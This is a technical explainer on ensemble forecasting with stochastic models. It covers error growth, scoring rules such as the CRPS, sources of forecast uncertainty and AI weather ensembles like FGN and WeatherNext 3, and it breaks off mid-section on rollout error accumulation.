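# Long-horizon forecasting with an ensemble of paths from one stochastic model

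## What an ensemble of forecast paths is

An ensemble forecast is a set of simulated futures that forecasters treat as a sample of what may happen. The forecaster runs a model many times, changing something slightly in each run, and uses the spread of the results to judge which outcomes are possible and how likely they are. Meteorologists developed the method, and economists, epidemiologists and demographers now use versions of it. Weather services are the largest routine users. Twice a day, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) starts 51 runs of its model that reach 15 days ahead, and once a day it starts another 101 that reach 46 days ahead, according to its forecasting system manual, *IFS Documentation* (2026).

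### A model, a path and an ensemble

A stochastic model is a set of rules for the future that includes chance, so that two runs from the same starting point give different results. Take a shop with monthly sales of about 100,000 euros. Counting in thousands, suppose that its sales follow this rule:

next month's sales = 100 + 0.8 × (this month's sales − 100) + noise

If this month's figure is 20 above the average, the expected figure for next month is 16 above it. A random shock from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 then moves the figure up or down. Starting from 120, a shock of −5 gives 116 − 5 = 111 for next month. The forecaster puts 111 back into the rule as "this month", draws another shock, and gets the figure for the month after. Repeatedly feeding each predicted value back into the rule is called a *rollout*. Twelve rounds produce one *path* (or trajectory), a simulated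 future with a value for every month. The *lead time* is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is about. The longest lead time, here twelve months, is the *horizon*.

Running the model again with new random shocks gives a second path. The computer generates the shocks from a starting number, the *sampling seed*, and the same seed reproduces the same path exactly. A set of paths for the same forecast is an *ensemble*, each path is a *member*, and the *spread* is the standard deviation of the members around their mean. In a storm forecast, for example, each member is one complete track, and the share of tracks that cross a city estimates the chance that the storm will hit it.

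### Why a single run makes a poor long-range forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. If the rule describes the shop's real sales perfectly, we can calculate the RMSE at each lead time exactly from the rule. The errors below are averages over many starting months.

| Lead time (months) | Mean of many paths that start from 120 | Spread of the paths, which is also the RMSE of their mean | RMSE of a single run |
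|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 112.8 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 110.2 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 105.2 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| 12 | 101.4 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Someone with no model could find from the shop's old accounts that sales average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Forecasters call such a long-run distribution the *climatology*, whatever the subject, and treat it as the forecast that takes no skill. Always forecasting 100 gives an RMSE of 10. From the second month onward, a single run of the model does worse than that, even though the model is perfect, because its error includes both its own random shocks and the unrelated shocks that will affect the real shop. Averaging many paths removes the model's random shocks, so the error of the average rises towards 10 but never exceeds it. By month twelve the good start has almost no influence left, and the best forecast is close to the climatology.

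The final gap between 14.1 and 10 is a factor of √2, which also appears in weather forecasting. Let *A* be the typical departure of the weather from its climatological average, and suppose that the model's weather departs from the average by as much. The mean squared difference between forecast and outcome is then *A*² + *A*² minus twice their covariance. As lead time grows, the covariance fades to zero, which leaves an RMSE of √2 × *A*. That is 41% above the error of a climatological forecast, according to ECMWF's user guide. Du, Mullen and Sanders (1997) give the same limit as a squared error of about twice the climatological variance. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* describes the limit as the difference between two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere, so two runs that began almost identically eventually differ by that much.

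What drives a weather forecast to that limit is mostly chaos, and much less any explicit dice-throwing in the model. Nobody can measure the present atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting state grow. A common description of the growth of the error *E* is

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = (\alpha E + \beta)\left(1 - \frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)$$

*Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) gives the standard interpretation of the three constants. Chaos multiplies small errors at the rate α, faults in the model add new error at the rate β, and *E*<sub>max</sub> is the saturation level, at which the forecast no longer depends on the starting state. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that errors in current AI weather models double roughly every 33 to 37 hours and that the growth curves begin to flatten after day 8. Large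 features can be predicted further ahead than small ones. ECMWF's guide gives about two days for fronts and small low-pressure systems, four for cyclones, and eight for the long planetary waves that set the general character of the weather.

Taken at face value, a doubling time of 35 hours means that each halving of the error in the starting state extends the forecast by about a day and a half. The gain in the real atmosphere is probably smaller. In physics-based models the smallest errors grow fastest, by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so better measurements bring diminishing returns. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models do not reproduce this rapid growth, which is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. The AI models are chaotic, but tiny errors grow in them at the same modest rate as larger ones,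 apparently because the training data lack the small, fast motions. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time instead of 24, small errors grew rapidly, and the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. For errors of a realistic size the two kinds of model behave alike, so an AI ensemble can still have a sensible spread, but it is poorly suited to finding out how far ahead anyone could ever forecast.

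Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, argues that medium-range weather forecasts need an ensemble even though they stay well inside the limit of about two weeks. He recalls that when the ensemble began to compete for computer time, some at ECMWF argued that a single run with the best possible model should be enough. But the two-week limit is an average. In a nonlinear system, the growth rate of errors depends on the state from which the forecast starts, and on some days errors grow very fast within hours. His example is the storm that struck southern England in October 1987. A few ensemble members with a violent storm would have warned people of hurricane-force gusts, whereas a note that the day's forecast was unreliable would not.

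### Single months and whole paths

An ensemble contains two kinds of information that are easy to confuse. The values of all the paths at month six give the *marginal distribution* for that month. The usual forecast chart, a central line with a shaded band, shows only marginal distributions. The *joint distribution* covers whole paths, including how the months depend on one another.

The difference matters when a decision involves more than one month. Suppose the shop breaches its loan terms if its sales over a quarter fall below 270, against an average of 300. Each month's marginal has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 once the forecast is far enough ahead that the starting month no longer matters. Someone who has only these marginals and treats the months as independent gets a standard deviation of 17 for the quarter's total and a 4% chance of a breach. But bad months tend to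 follow bad months under this rule, and including that dependence raises the standard deviation to 27 and the chance of a breach to 14%.

With an ensemble, the calculation is to add up each path's three months and find the share of totals below 270. A large enough random sample can stand in for any distribution, and the frequency of an event among the members approximates its probability. Judd, Smith and Weisheimer (2007) make this point for weather models, where the joint distribution has millions of variables and no one could write it down. The paths must stay whole, because shuffling each month's values among the members would leave every marginal unchanged but give the wrong answer about the loan.

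### Noise inside the model and doubt about the model

The monthly shocks are noise inside the model. More paths sample that noise more thoroughly but don't reduce it, and they can't correct a mistake in the rule. The owner estimated the rule's numbers (100, 0.8 and 6) from a few years of accounts and may have them wrong, or the rule may no longer apply because a competitor opened across the street. Suppose the true long-run average has dropped to 90. Every path still drifts towards 100, so after a year the mean of a million paths is about 10 too high, and nothing in the ensemble shows the error.

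More data or a better model can reduce this second kind of doubt, but more runs of the same model cannot. To show it in the spread, the forecaster has to vary the model as well, for instance by giving each path its own plausible values for the three numbers. If the model is a neural network, the forecaster can train it several times with different *training seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. Each seed yields a somewhat different model.

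Weather forecasters are also uncertain about the starting state, and at first they thought this accounted for nearly all the uncertainty in a forecast. ECMWF's early ensembles varied only the starting state, because there was evidence that differences between two centres' forecasts usually came from their estimates of the present weather and seldom from their models. But by day 7 outside the tropics, and by day 3 within them, the ensemble was *underdispersed*, meaning its spread was too small for the errors that occurred. Palmer attributes this to the ensemble not representing model uncertainty. Making the starting states differ more would have corrected the spread at day 7 but made it too large in the first days.

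The two sources, error in the starting state and error in the model, are hard to separate even with hindsight. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) builds on the pair's earlier work, in which they adjusted the starting states of past forecasts by the AI model GraphCast until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average across 732 dates. In another model, Pangu-Weather, the same adjusted states reduced the error by at most 21%, on day 4. A gain that came only from more accurate starting states should have carried over to any good model, so much of the adjustment seems to have compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

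The new experiments support that reading. Adjusting the model's weights instead of the starting state gave a similar improvement, so a good fit to the outcome is not enough to tell which of the two caused the error. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. The gap between the two models' error reductions shrank from 64% to 10%. Separating the two sources of error required a second, independent model, which a forecaster with many runs of one model does not have.

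### How the method arose

Experiments with global weather models in the 1960s had suggested that useful forecasts might reach ten days or more. Edward Epstein's *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969) treated the laws of the atmosphere as fully deterministic but the starting state as a probability distribution, because observations can never be exact or dense enough. The forecast comes from solving an equation for how that distribution changes over time, which Epstein could do only approximately. *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (Lewis, 2014) explains that he directly calculated the changing means, variances and covariances of the variables, without a collection of separate runs. On a small set of equations, the method gave clearly smaller squared errors than a single deterministic forecast. It is impractical for large models because a model with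 *n* variables has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> for the roughly one billion variables of ECMWF's present model.

In 1974 Cecil Leith analysed Monte Carlo forecasting, a method that takes less computation and that weather centres later adopted. Forecasters draw a limited number of starting states at random, run the ordinary model from each, and treat the results as a sample. Leith required the starting states to fairly represent the real uncertainty about the atmosphere.

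Forecasters put the idea into practice a decade later. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, was selling 30-day forecasts based on statistical methods, and its staff knew that two runs of a numerical model started 12 hours apart would diverge radically within a month. In November 1985 they began to issue probabilities from seven runs, each started from an analysis 12 hours after the previous one. Palmer, who worked on the system, believes it was the first real-time ensemble forecast made with numerical models of the atmosphere. ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction began running medium-range ensembles in late 1992. By ECMWF's account, its ensemble had 33 members on a grid of about 210 kilometres. Barkmeijer and colleagues (2012) record in *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* that it ran three times a week and forecast up to ten days ahead.

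In economics, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published an article on combining forecasts in the same year as Epstein. It later appeared in Granger's collected papers as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They weighted two separate sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers by their past errors and showed that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They advised against discarding the worse forecast, because it nearly always contains some independent information. It may use variables that the better forecast ignores, or assume a different relationship between the variables. They added that when forecasts differ in this assumption, combining them does not guarantee an improvement over the better one.

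### Many runs of one model, or several models

Both traditions average forecasts, but they differ in how much averaging reduces the error, which depends on how correlated the forecasts' errors are. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The variance halves when the errors are uncorrelated, but falls by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9.

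Runs of one model differ in their shocks or their starting states, and averaging removes the errors that come from those differences. The runs share everything else, including the equations, the training data and a wrong long-run average. The errors from these shared features are perfectly correlated across runs, so averaging cannot remove them. Separate models may at least err in different ways. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) accordingly limits its review of fifty years of research to forecasts from separate models, and the gains it reports do not carry over to repeated runs of a single one. Wang and colleagues also observe that forecasters usually train separate models on overlapping information with similar methods, and that combining them then brings little benefit.

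Weather services use both kinds of variety. Thirteen centres send their ensembles to a shared archive because, according to the article *TIGGE at 20* (2026), they use different models and represent uncertainty differently. Comparing the ensembles can therefore show where forecasts agree or diverge and how well each ensemble captures the uncertainty.

### Scores for a forecast distribution

RMSE judges a single number, such as the ensemble mean. It ignores the rest of the distribution, and judging that takes other tools.

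The standard tool for scoring forecasts of a yes-or-no event is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster can have it by quoting the climatology every day. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) therefore pair it with sharpness in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, where a forecast distribution should be statistically reliable and still narrow enough to be informative.

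The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) measures how far a whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome, and again lower is better. For an ensemble with members *x*₁ to *x*<sub>M</sub> and an outcome *y*, the standard formula is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i - x_j|$$

The first term is the average distance of the members from the outcome. The second is half the average distance between members, counting every ordered pair and each member's zero distance from itself. For example, if the four members are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the outcome is 5, the distances from the outcome are 3, 1, 1 and 3, which average 2. The six pairs of different members are 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2 apart, which add up to 20, or 40 with each pair counted in both directions. Dividing by 16 gives 2.5, and half of that is 1.25. The score is 2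 − 1.25 = 0.75.

A second calculation gives the same result. *Ensemble size* (Leutbecher, 2017) describes the CRPS as the mean squared error of the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability of an outcome at or below each threshold. Between 2 and 4, the ensemble puts that probability at 1/4, against a correct value of 0. Between 4 and 5 it is 1/2 against 0, between 5 and 6 it is 1/2 against 1, and between 6 and 8 it is 3/4 against 1. Squaring each gap gives the Brier score at those thresholds, and the CRPS adds these scores up over all possible thresholds. Multiplying each squared gap by the width of its interval and summing gives 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.75.

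The mean of those four members is exactly 5, so the ensemble mean had no error, and the score of 0.75 comes entirely from the spread. An ensemble of 5, 5, 5 and 5 would have scored 0. If the outcome had been 9, that narrower ensemble would have scored 4 and the wider one 4 − 1.25 = 2.75. With a single member, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so one run can be compared directly with many, although this form of the formula also penalizes small ensembles for their size. *Forecast skill horizon* defines the horizon as the lead time at which an ensemble stops beating the climatological distribution on CRPS.

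### The order of the work

To build an ensemble forecast, the forecaster first chooses what to vary between runs, such as the random draws, the starting state, the parameters, or the model itself. The forecaster then runs each path out to the horizon and decides how many paths the question needs, since estimating the chance of a rare event takes far more paths than estimating an average. The next step is to test the ensemble on *hindcasts*, forecasts for past dates that use only what was known at the time, and score each lead time separately. The test usually reveals a bias or too little spread, which the forecaster corrects, perhaps by giving some members more weight than others. It makes sense to combine the paths into one forecast or a few scenarios only after these steps, by averaging probabilities (a *linear pool*) or using another rule.

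## Choosing what to vary between runs

Runs of a model can differ in their starting state, the random shocks they receive, the values of the model's parameters, or the training that produced the model. Each is a different source of forecast error, and these sources matter at different lead times. An ensemble that varies only the shocks can look reliable for the first few steps but be badly overconfident later, because the forecast uncertainty due to a parameter can grow faster than the uncertainty due to the shocks.

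### Starting states

The simplest method is to add random noise to the best estimate of present conditions, with the noise about as large as the estimate's likely error. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus did this in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026). Lorenz '96 is a small set of chaotic equations used as a stand-in for the atmosphere. The standard deviation of their noise was 5% of the system's long-run standard deviation.

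Random noise works less well in a full weather model. The real errors in an estimate of today's weather have usually grown during earlier forecasts, so they follow patterns that the atmosphere amplifies. Most random disturbances don't match these patterns, so they fade at first and leave the members too close together. *Bred vectors*, which Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay introduced in 1993, address this problem. The forecaster runs the model from the best estimate and again from a slightly disturbed copy. After a fixed interval, they subtract one run from the other, rescale the difference to the size of the original disturbance, add it back to the undisturbed run, and continue. After repeated cycles, the fastest-growing patterns dominate the difference.

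*Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) applies breeding to an AI weather model. The process starts from noise correlated over about 500 km, and the final disturbance, or bred vector, is 0.35 times the model's typical error at 48 hours. Adding each vector to the starting state gives one member and subtracting it gives another, so the pair stays centred on the best estimate.

How long the starting state matters depends on the system. Under the shop's sales rule, an error of 5 in this month's figure shrinks to 4 next month and to 0.3 after a year. In a chaotic system, the error grows until it reaches the saturation level. In the full Lorenz '96 system, the distance between members grew exponentially for the equivalent of about ten days and levelled off after 15 to 20 days. The disturbances determined how quickly the paths separated but did not affect how far apart they ended up.

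### Noise at each step

Noise represents influences that the model leaves out, such as a customer's whim or a cloud smaller than the model's grid. The computer draws new noise at each step, using the sampling seed. Similarly, a language model's repeated answers to the same prompt differ only through the random choice of each word.

The forecaster has to set the size of the noise. One way is to give it the same standard deviation as the model's one-step prediction errors. Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, instead ran short ensembles in Lorenz '96 and adjusted the noise to minimize the CRPS over whole paths. Their method gave better short-range forecasts than fitting the noise to single steps, probably because it also accounts for how errors build up along a path.

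The persistence of the noise matters as much as its size. If a path adds up *h* independent shocks with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the total is *h*. If each shock instead has a correlation of ρ with the one before, the variance over a long horizon is approximately

$$h \times \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.9, the long-horizon variance is 19 times what uncorrelated errors would give, and the spread is more than four times as large, even though the one-step errors are the same size. A forecaster who measures the size of these errors but ignores their correlation will get a good spread for tomorrow but far too little for next month.

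Kühbacher and colleagues tested this for chaotic paths. They used a Lorenz '96 system with eight slow variables, each coupled to 32 fast ones. Their forecast models contained only the slow variables and replaced the fast ones with a formula, much as a weather model replaces individual clouds. They took 300 points from a long run of the full system, made 20 slightly different starting states from each point, and ran the model 20 times from each state with different noise. This crossed design let them calculate how much of the spread came from the starting states and how much from the noise. Giving every member its own starting state and its own noise, as many weather services do, produces an equally good forecast but doesn't allow the two contributions to be separated.

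In the Lorenz '96 experiments, varying only the starting states gave too little spread. Among the models with noise, those whose noise persisted from step to step had spread that came closest to matching their errors. A cubic formula plus persistent noise was the best calibrated at the longer lead times, slightly ahead of neural networks that could represent far more complicated distributions. The networks had somewhat smaller errors. Even in the best models, spread fell further below the errors as lead time increased. The ranking may not carry over to real weather models, because Lorenz '96 is simple enough to favour simple formulas.

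Some forecast models keep one random draw fixed for a whole path, which has the same effect as an uncertain parameter. *Variational Streaming Flow* (Hsu, Gwak and colleagues, 2026) does this with a random vector drawn at the start of each path. It is meant for systems where the same observed state can lead to clearly different futures, and the fixed vector can keep a path on one branch. *IRENE* (Camilletti, Franch and colleagues, 2026), a rain forecasting model for Italy, instead draws new noise for every five-minute step so that the members diverge gradually.

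### Parameters

Suppose a quantity *y* changes at each step by a constant drift *m* plus a random shock *e*:

$$y(t) = y(t-1) + m + e$$

The shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, so after *h* steps they contribute a variance of *h*. The forecaster has estimated the drift *m* from past data, with a standard error of 0.1. An error in the drift repeats at every step, so after *h* steps the total is off by *h* times that error, which contributes a variance of 0.01*h*². The two variances are equal at *h* = 100.

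If the forecaster varies only the sampling seed, every path has the same estimated drift, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty in that estimate. At *h* steps ahead, its 90% range extends 1.645 × √*h* on either side of the mean, when it should extend 1.645 × √(*h* + 0.01*h*²).

| Steps ahead | Standard deviation from shocks | Standard deviation from drift | Both together | Outcomes inside the "90%" range |
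|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 89.8% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 88.3% |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 85.9% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 75.5% |
| 400 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 44.7 | 53.8% |

A test on forecasts ten steps ahead would hardly reveal the problem, but at 400 steps the range misses almost half the outcomes.

A forecaster would have an uncertainty of 0.1 about the drift after observing 100 past steps, since the standard error of an average of *n* shocks is 1/√*n*. With *n* past steps, uncertainty about the drift adds *h*²/*n* to the variance of a forecast *h* steps ahead, while the shocks add *h*. For a process of this kind, the drift is therefore the larger source of uncertainty when the forecast horizon is longer than the past record.

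The remedy is to draw *m* once for each path from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and keep it for the entire path. Drawing a new *m* at every step would be a mistake because the errors would largely cancel, and the spread at step 100 would be 10.05 instead of 14.1.

Parameter uncertainty is not always important. Kühbacher and colleagues drew the coefficients of their cubic formula from the range that the data allowed, but they had so much training data that this range was very narrow, and the ensemble was clearly underdispersed. It lacked the variability that no cubic formula can represent. Ephrati and Woodfield review earlier experiments on the same equations in which random forcing likewise gave better ensembles than perturbed parameters. Those forecasts were short compared with the data they were based on, so they resemble the top rows of the table. A forecast of the next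 fifty years from fifty years of annual data is closer to the bottom rows.

The results in the table also depend on errors accumulating without limit. In the shop's sales rule, sales return to their average, so the effects of a wrong average and of the shocks both stop growing after a year or so. It helps to work out which errors accumulate before deciding what to vary.

### Climate projections

Climate scientists have measured how the sources of uncertainty change with lead time, using a method that Hawkins and Sutton published in 2009. The method divides the uncertainty of a projection into three parts. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation of the climate, which differs between runs of one model. Model uncertainty arises because the climate's response to a given path of emissions differs between models. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions.

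In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with newer simulations, including 16 to 100 runs of each of seven models. They measured internal variability as the variance among runs of one model, averaged over the seven models, and model uncertainty as the variance among the seven ensemble means. For scenario uncertainty, they averaged many models under each emissions scenario and took the variance among those averages.

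They also applied the division to one run from each of 21 models in CMIP6, an international archive. The table gives the shares for ten-year average temperatures, calculated at each place and then averaged over the globe. Each figure for internal variability is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Decade | Internal variability | Model | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
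| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

The sequence resembles the one in the drift example. Natural fluctuations stay about the same size throughout the century, while the differences between models and between scenarios keep growing. So running one climate model many times would cover more than half of the uncertainty about local temperatures in the first decade, but almost none of it by the 2080s.

These percentages depend on the models and on what is being forecast. In CMIP5, the previous generation of the archive, scenarios already accounted for 65% of the uncertainty at mid-century, partly because the models' warming projections differed less and partly because the scenarios began to diverge in 2006 instead of 2015. For winter precipitation near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty at the end of the century, so many runs of one model remain informative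 there.

Repeated runs also improve estimates of model uncertainty. Hawkins and Sutton had only one run per model, so they fitted a smooth curve to each run and treated it as the model's response to emissions. A slow natural fluctuation can bend that curve and be mistaken for a difference between models. Lehner and colleagues checked this by applying the method to many runs of a single model as if each came from a different one. The correct model uncertainty was zero, but the method attributed about 10% of the total uncertainty to it for global temperature around 2020. For temperature over the British Isles, the false share peaked at 10% to 50%, depending on the model.

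Forecasters usually make a separate ensemble for each scenario, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the scenarios. They can draw a drift from a bell curve that the data support, but they have no such curve for climate policy. Lehner and colleagues point out that the average across scenarios is no more likely than any one of them. The parameters within each climate model are another source of uncertainty. Perturbed-parameter ensembles explore it, but the archives mix the effect of parameters with the other differences between models.

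### Models trained from different seeds

A neural network may have millions of parameters, and nobody can write down the range of values that the data allow. Retraining the network from another seed gives another set of values that fits the data about as well. The trained networks should agree where the data determine the prediction, but may disagree elsewhere. *Huge Ensembles Part I* combines 29 networks trained this way with bred vectors, and *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, 2024) extends this combination to 7,424 members.

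Google DeepMind's weather model FGN (functional generative network) combines retraining with noise at each step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes training four networks separately and taking an equal number of paths from each. The differences between networks were intended to represent what the training data leave uncertain, and the noise to represent what the recorded state of the weather does not determine. Each path uses the same network from beginning to end, just as each path in the drift example keeps its own value of *m*.

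Each path forecasts the weather up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. At each step, the network calculates the next state of the weather from the previous two. The computer also draws 32 new random numbers from a normal distribution and passes them to the layers that rescale signals inside the network. Each draw has the same effect as a small change to the network's weights, so all paths can start from the same two states and still produce different forecasts.

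During training, the network predicts the same weather twice, with different noise each time. Alet and colleagues score the predictions with a version of the CRPS that does not penalize an ensemble for being small. With two predictions, this score is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. If the noise is too weak, the predictions are nearly equal and often miss on the same side. If it is too strong, both sometimes land far from the outcome on the same side. The average score is lowest when the predictions are draws from the true distribution, so training also adjusts the size of the noise.

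This score measures each place and variable separately, so it doesn't directly reward a realistic weather map. Forecasts for London and Oxford could each score well even if the same run put a storm over London and clear skies over Oxford. FGN nevertheless produces coherent maps. Alet and colleagues suggest this is because the same 32 random numbers affect the whole globe and must account for all the variation in 87 million output values. The easiest way to score well everywhere may then be to learn how places vary together. They offer this as speculation, but the results fit it. When they averaged the weather over regions of various sizes before scoring it, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% lower than that of GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble model.

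GenCast generates each step by gradually refining random noise, which takes many passes through the network. FGN needs only one pass per step and produces a 15-day path eight times faster, although it is larger and takes twice as many steps. Alet and colleagues compared 56-member ensembles from the two models on the weather of 2023, which they had not used in training or development. They also compared GenCast with reduced versions of FGN to find out which features mattered. A target in the table is one combination of variable, altitude and lead time.

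| Version of FGN | Targets where it did as well as GenCast or better | Average reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One network of GenCast's size, 12-hour steps, trained on single steps | 91% | 2.7% |
| The same, with further training on rollouts of up to eight steps | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Full model: four larger networks, 6-hour steps, rollout training | 99.9% | 6.5% |

Much of the improvement therefore came without retraining from other seeds. The last row differs in the number of networks, their size and the length of the step, so the comparison does not show how much the four seeds contributed. Learned noise in a single network was still enough to compete with the best earlier AI ensemble.

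The full model's spread stayed close to its error at all lead times. Its CRPS was on average 10.8% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At lead times of three to five and a half days, FGN's mean forecast of a tropical cyclone's position was about as accurate as GenCast's at a lead time one day shorter. Part of that gain came from FGN's shorter steps, which help software follow a storm from one map to the next. But a version with 12-hour steps still did better than GenCast from day two onward.

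Alet and colleagues replaced one of the four networks during development because some of its rollouts for 2022, the year reserved for such checks, were unstable. They discovered this by examining how the variation in the forecasts was divided between large and small weather features. They trained the replacement from a new seed and confirmed on the same year that it behaved normally. The defective network would have added spread to the ensemble, but that spread would have come from a fault in training and given users no information about the weather.

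### WeatherNext 3

Google runs FGN operationally as WeatherNext 2, with 64 members. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which keeps the 64 members, the noise at each step and the training on CRPS. The new model also takes in satellite images directly, starts a new forecast every hour, and predicts surface weather on a finer grid. For most variables above the surface, its medium-range CRPS is about 5% lower than its predecessor's, equivalent to roughly six hours of extra lead time.

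The main change to the ensemble in WeatherNext 3 is the use of two separately trained networks instead of four. To make up for the lost variety, Rasp and colleagues added *epistemic dropout*, which switches off a random selection of a network's internal units. During training, the two predictions that share a score also share the same selection, so the network cannot use dropout to produce the spread that the score rewards. In a real forecast, every member gets its own selection at every step, which adds spread beyond what the network learned.

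A network learns how uncertain to be from its errors on the training data, but its errors on new weather are larger. The extra spread from dropout corrects for this. Rasp and colleagues report that dropout was important for preserving the spread, given the larger networks and fewer seeds. Judging by the drift example, though, dropout is an imperfect substitute for more networks. A dropout selection that changes every six hours represents short-lived errors well, but an error that persists through the whole forecast can differ between members only if they come from different networks.

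WeatherNext 3's ensemble is still too narrow for the intensity and size of tropical cyclones. It is generally more underdispersed than WeatherNext 2's, even though its errors are slightly smaller. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger networks fit the cyclone records in the training data too closely.

Another flaw appears only in individual paths. In the model's weather station forecasts, one member may be too warm over the entire globe for six hours and then change abruptly when the computer draws new noise. The median and other quantiles at a single station are largely unaffected, because the members' offsets differ. But someone estimating heating demand across a continent needs whole paths and could get a misleading answer, because an offset shared by all places does not average out. Rasp and colleagues largely removed a similar problem in the rain and cloud forecasts by also scoring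 the global average during training. They did not do this for the station forecasts because it made other artifacts worse.

### Useful spread and mere scatter

Varying a setting between runs gives a useful measure of uncertainty only if two conditions hold. First, each setting must be plausible, meaning that the forecaster could not have ruled it out from the evidence available when issuing the forecast. A starting state should lie within the measurement error, a parameter should lie within the range that the data allow, and a retrained network should pass the same checks as the others. Second, the resulting spread must match the forecast error. If the outcome behaves like one more member of the ensemble, then over many forecasts the spread should about equal the RMSE of the ensemble mean, apart from a small correction for the number of members.

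The ensemble's spread should match the forecast error at every lead time, not just one. In the drift example, a forecaster who ignores the uncertain drift could still get the right spread at step 100 by raising the standard deviation of the shocks from 1 to 1.41. But the spread would then be 40% too large at step 1, and at step 400 it would be 28 instead of 45. A mismatch that changes with lead time suggests that the forecaster has varied the wrong thing.

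The spread can also match the error at every location but be wrong for the average over them. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) reports experiments with ensembles made by randomly changing the trained weights of ordinary AI weather models. At single grid points, the spread matched the error well. For the average over the whole map, three ways of perturbing one of the models gave a spread between 1.8 and 3.0 times the error at ten days. Each altered network's forecasts were slightly too high or too low almost everywhere, and these offsets kept growing. Restricting the changes to the part of the network that handles the largest weather patterns lowered the ratio of spread to error to 0.83. Checking only individual locations would have missed the problem, so the forecaster should test the spread of the quantity that the decision depends on.

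Ensembles more often have too little spread than too much. The ensembles in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026), a method for forecasting rain over the next few hours, have 16 members and a spread of only about 0.43 times the error. The paper mentions larger ensembles as a possible improvement, but extra members drawn from the same distribution would change that ratio by only a few percent. Repeating the forecasts with three different sampling seeds changed the scores by less than 0.001, even though the spread was far too small.

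The ratio of spread to error can also improve without added variety. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) compares an AI model with a physics-based one in a system that repeatedly makes short ensemble forecasts and corrects them with new observations. Both ensembles were underdispersed, which the paper attributes partly to model errors that neither ensemble represented. The gap between spread and error was generally smaller for the AI model because its mean forecast was more accurate. The two models' spreads were comparable. A forecaster who sees the ratio move towards 1 should therefore check whether the spread has risen or the error has fallen.

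## Running each path out to a long horizon

A rollout reaches a distant month one step at a time, feeding each prediction into the next step. Direct prediction predicts that month from the present in one calculation, using either a separate model for each lead time or one network that outputs every step at once. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) describes decades of movement back and forth between the two methods. A rollout can run to any horizon but accumulates errors. Direct prediction avoids this feedback, but it requires more computation when each lead time needs its own model, and it treats the steps as independent of each other.

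### How errors build up

Each step of a rollout makes a new error and also passes on the old ones. Suppose that one step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any existing error by at most λ. After *h* steps, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots+\lambda^{h-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^h-1}{\lambda-1}$$

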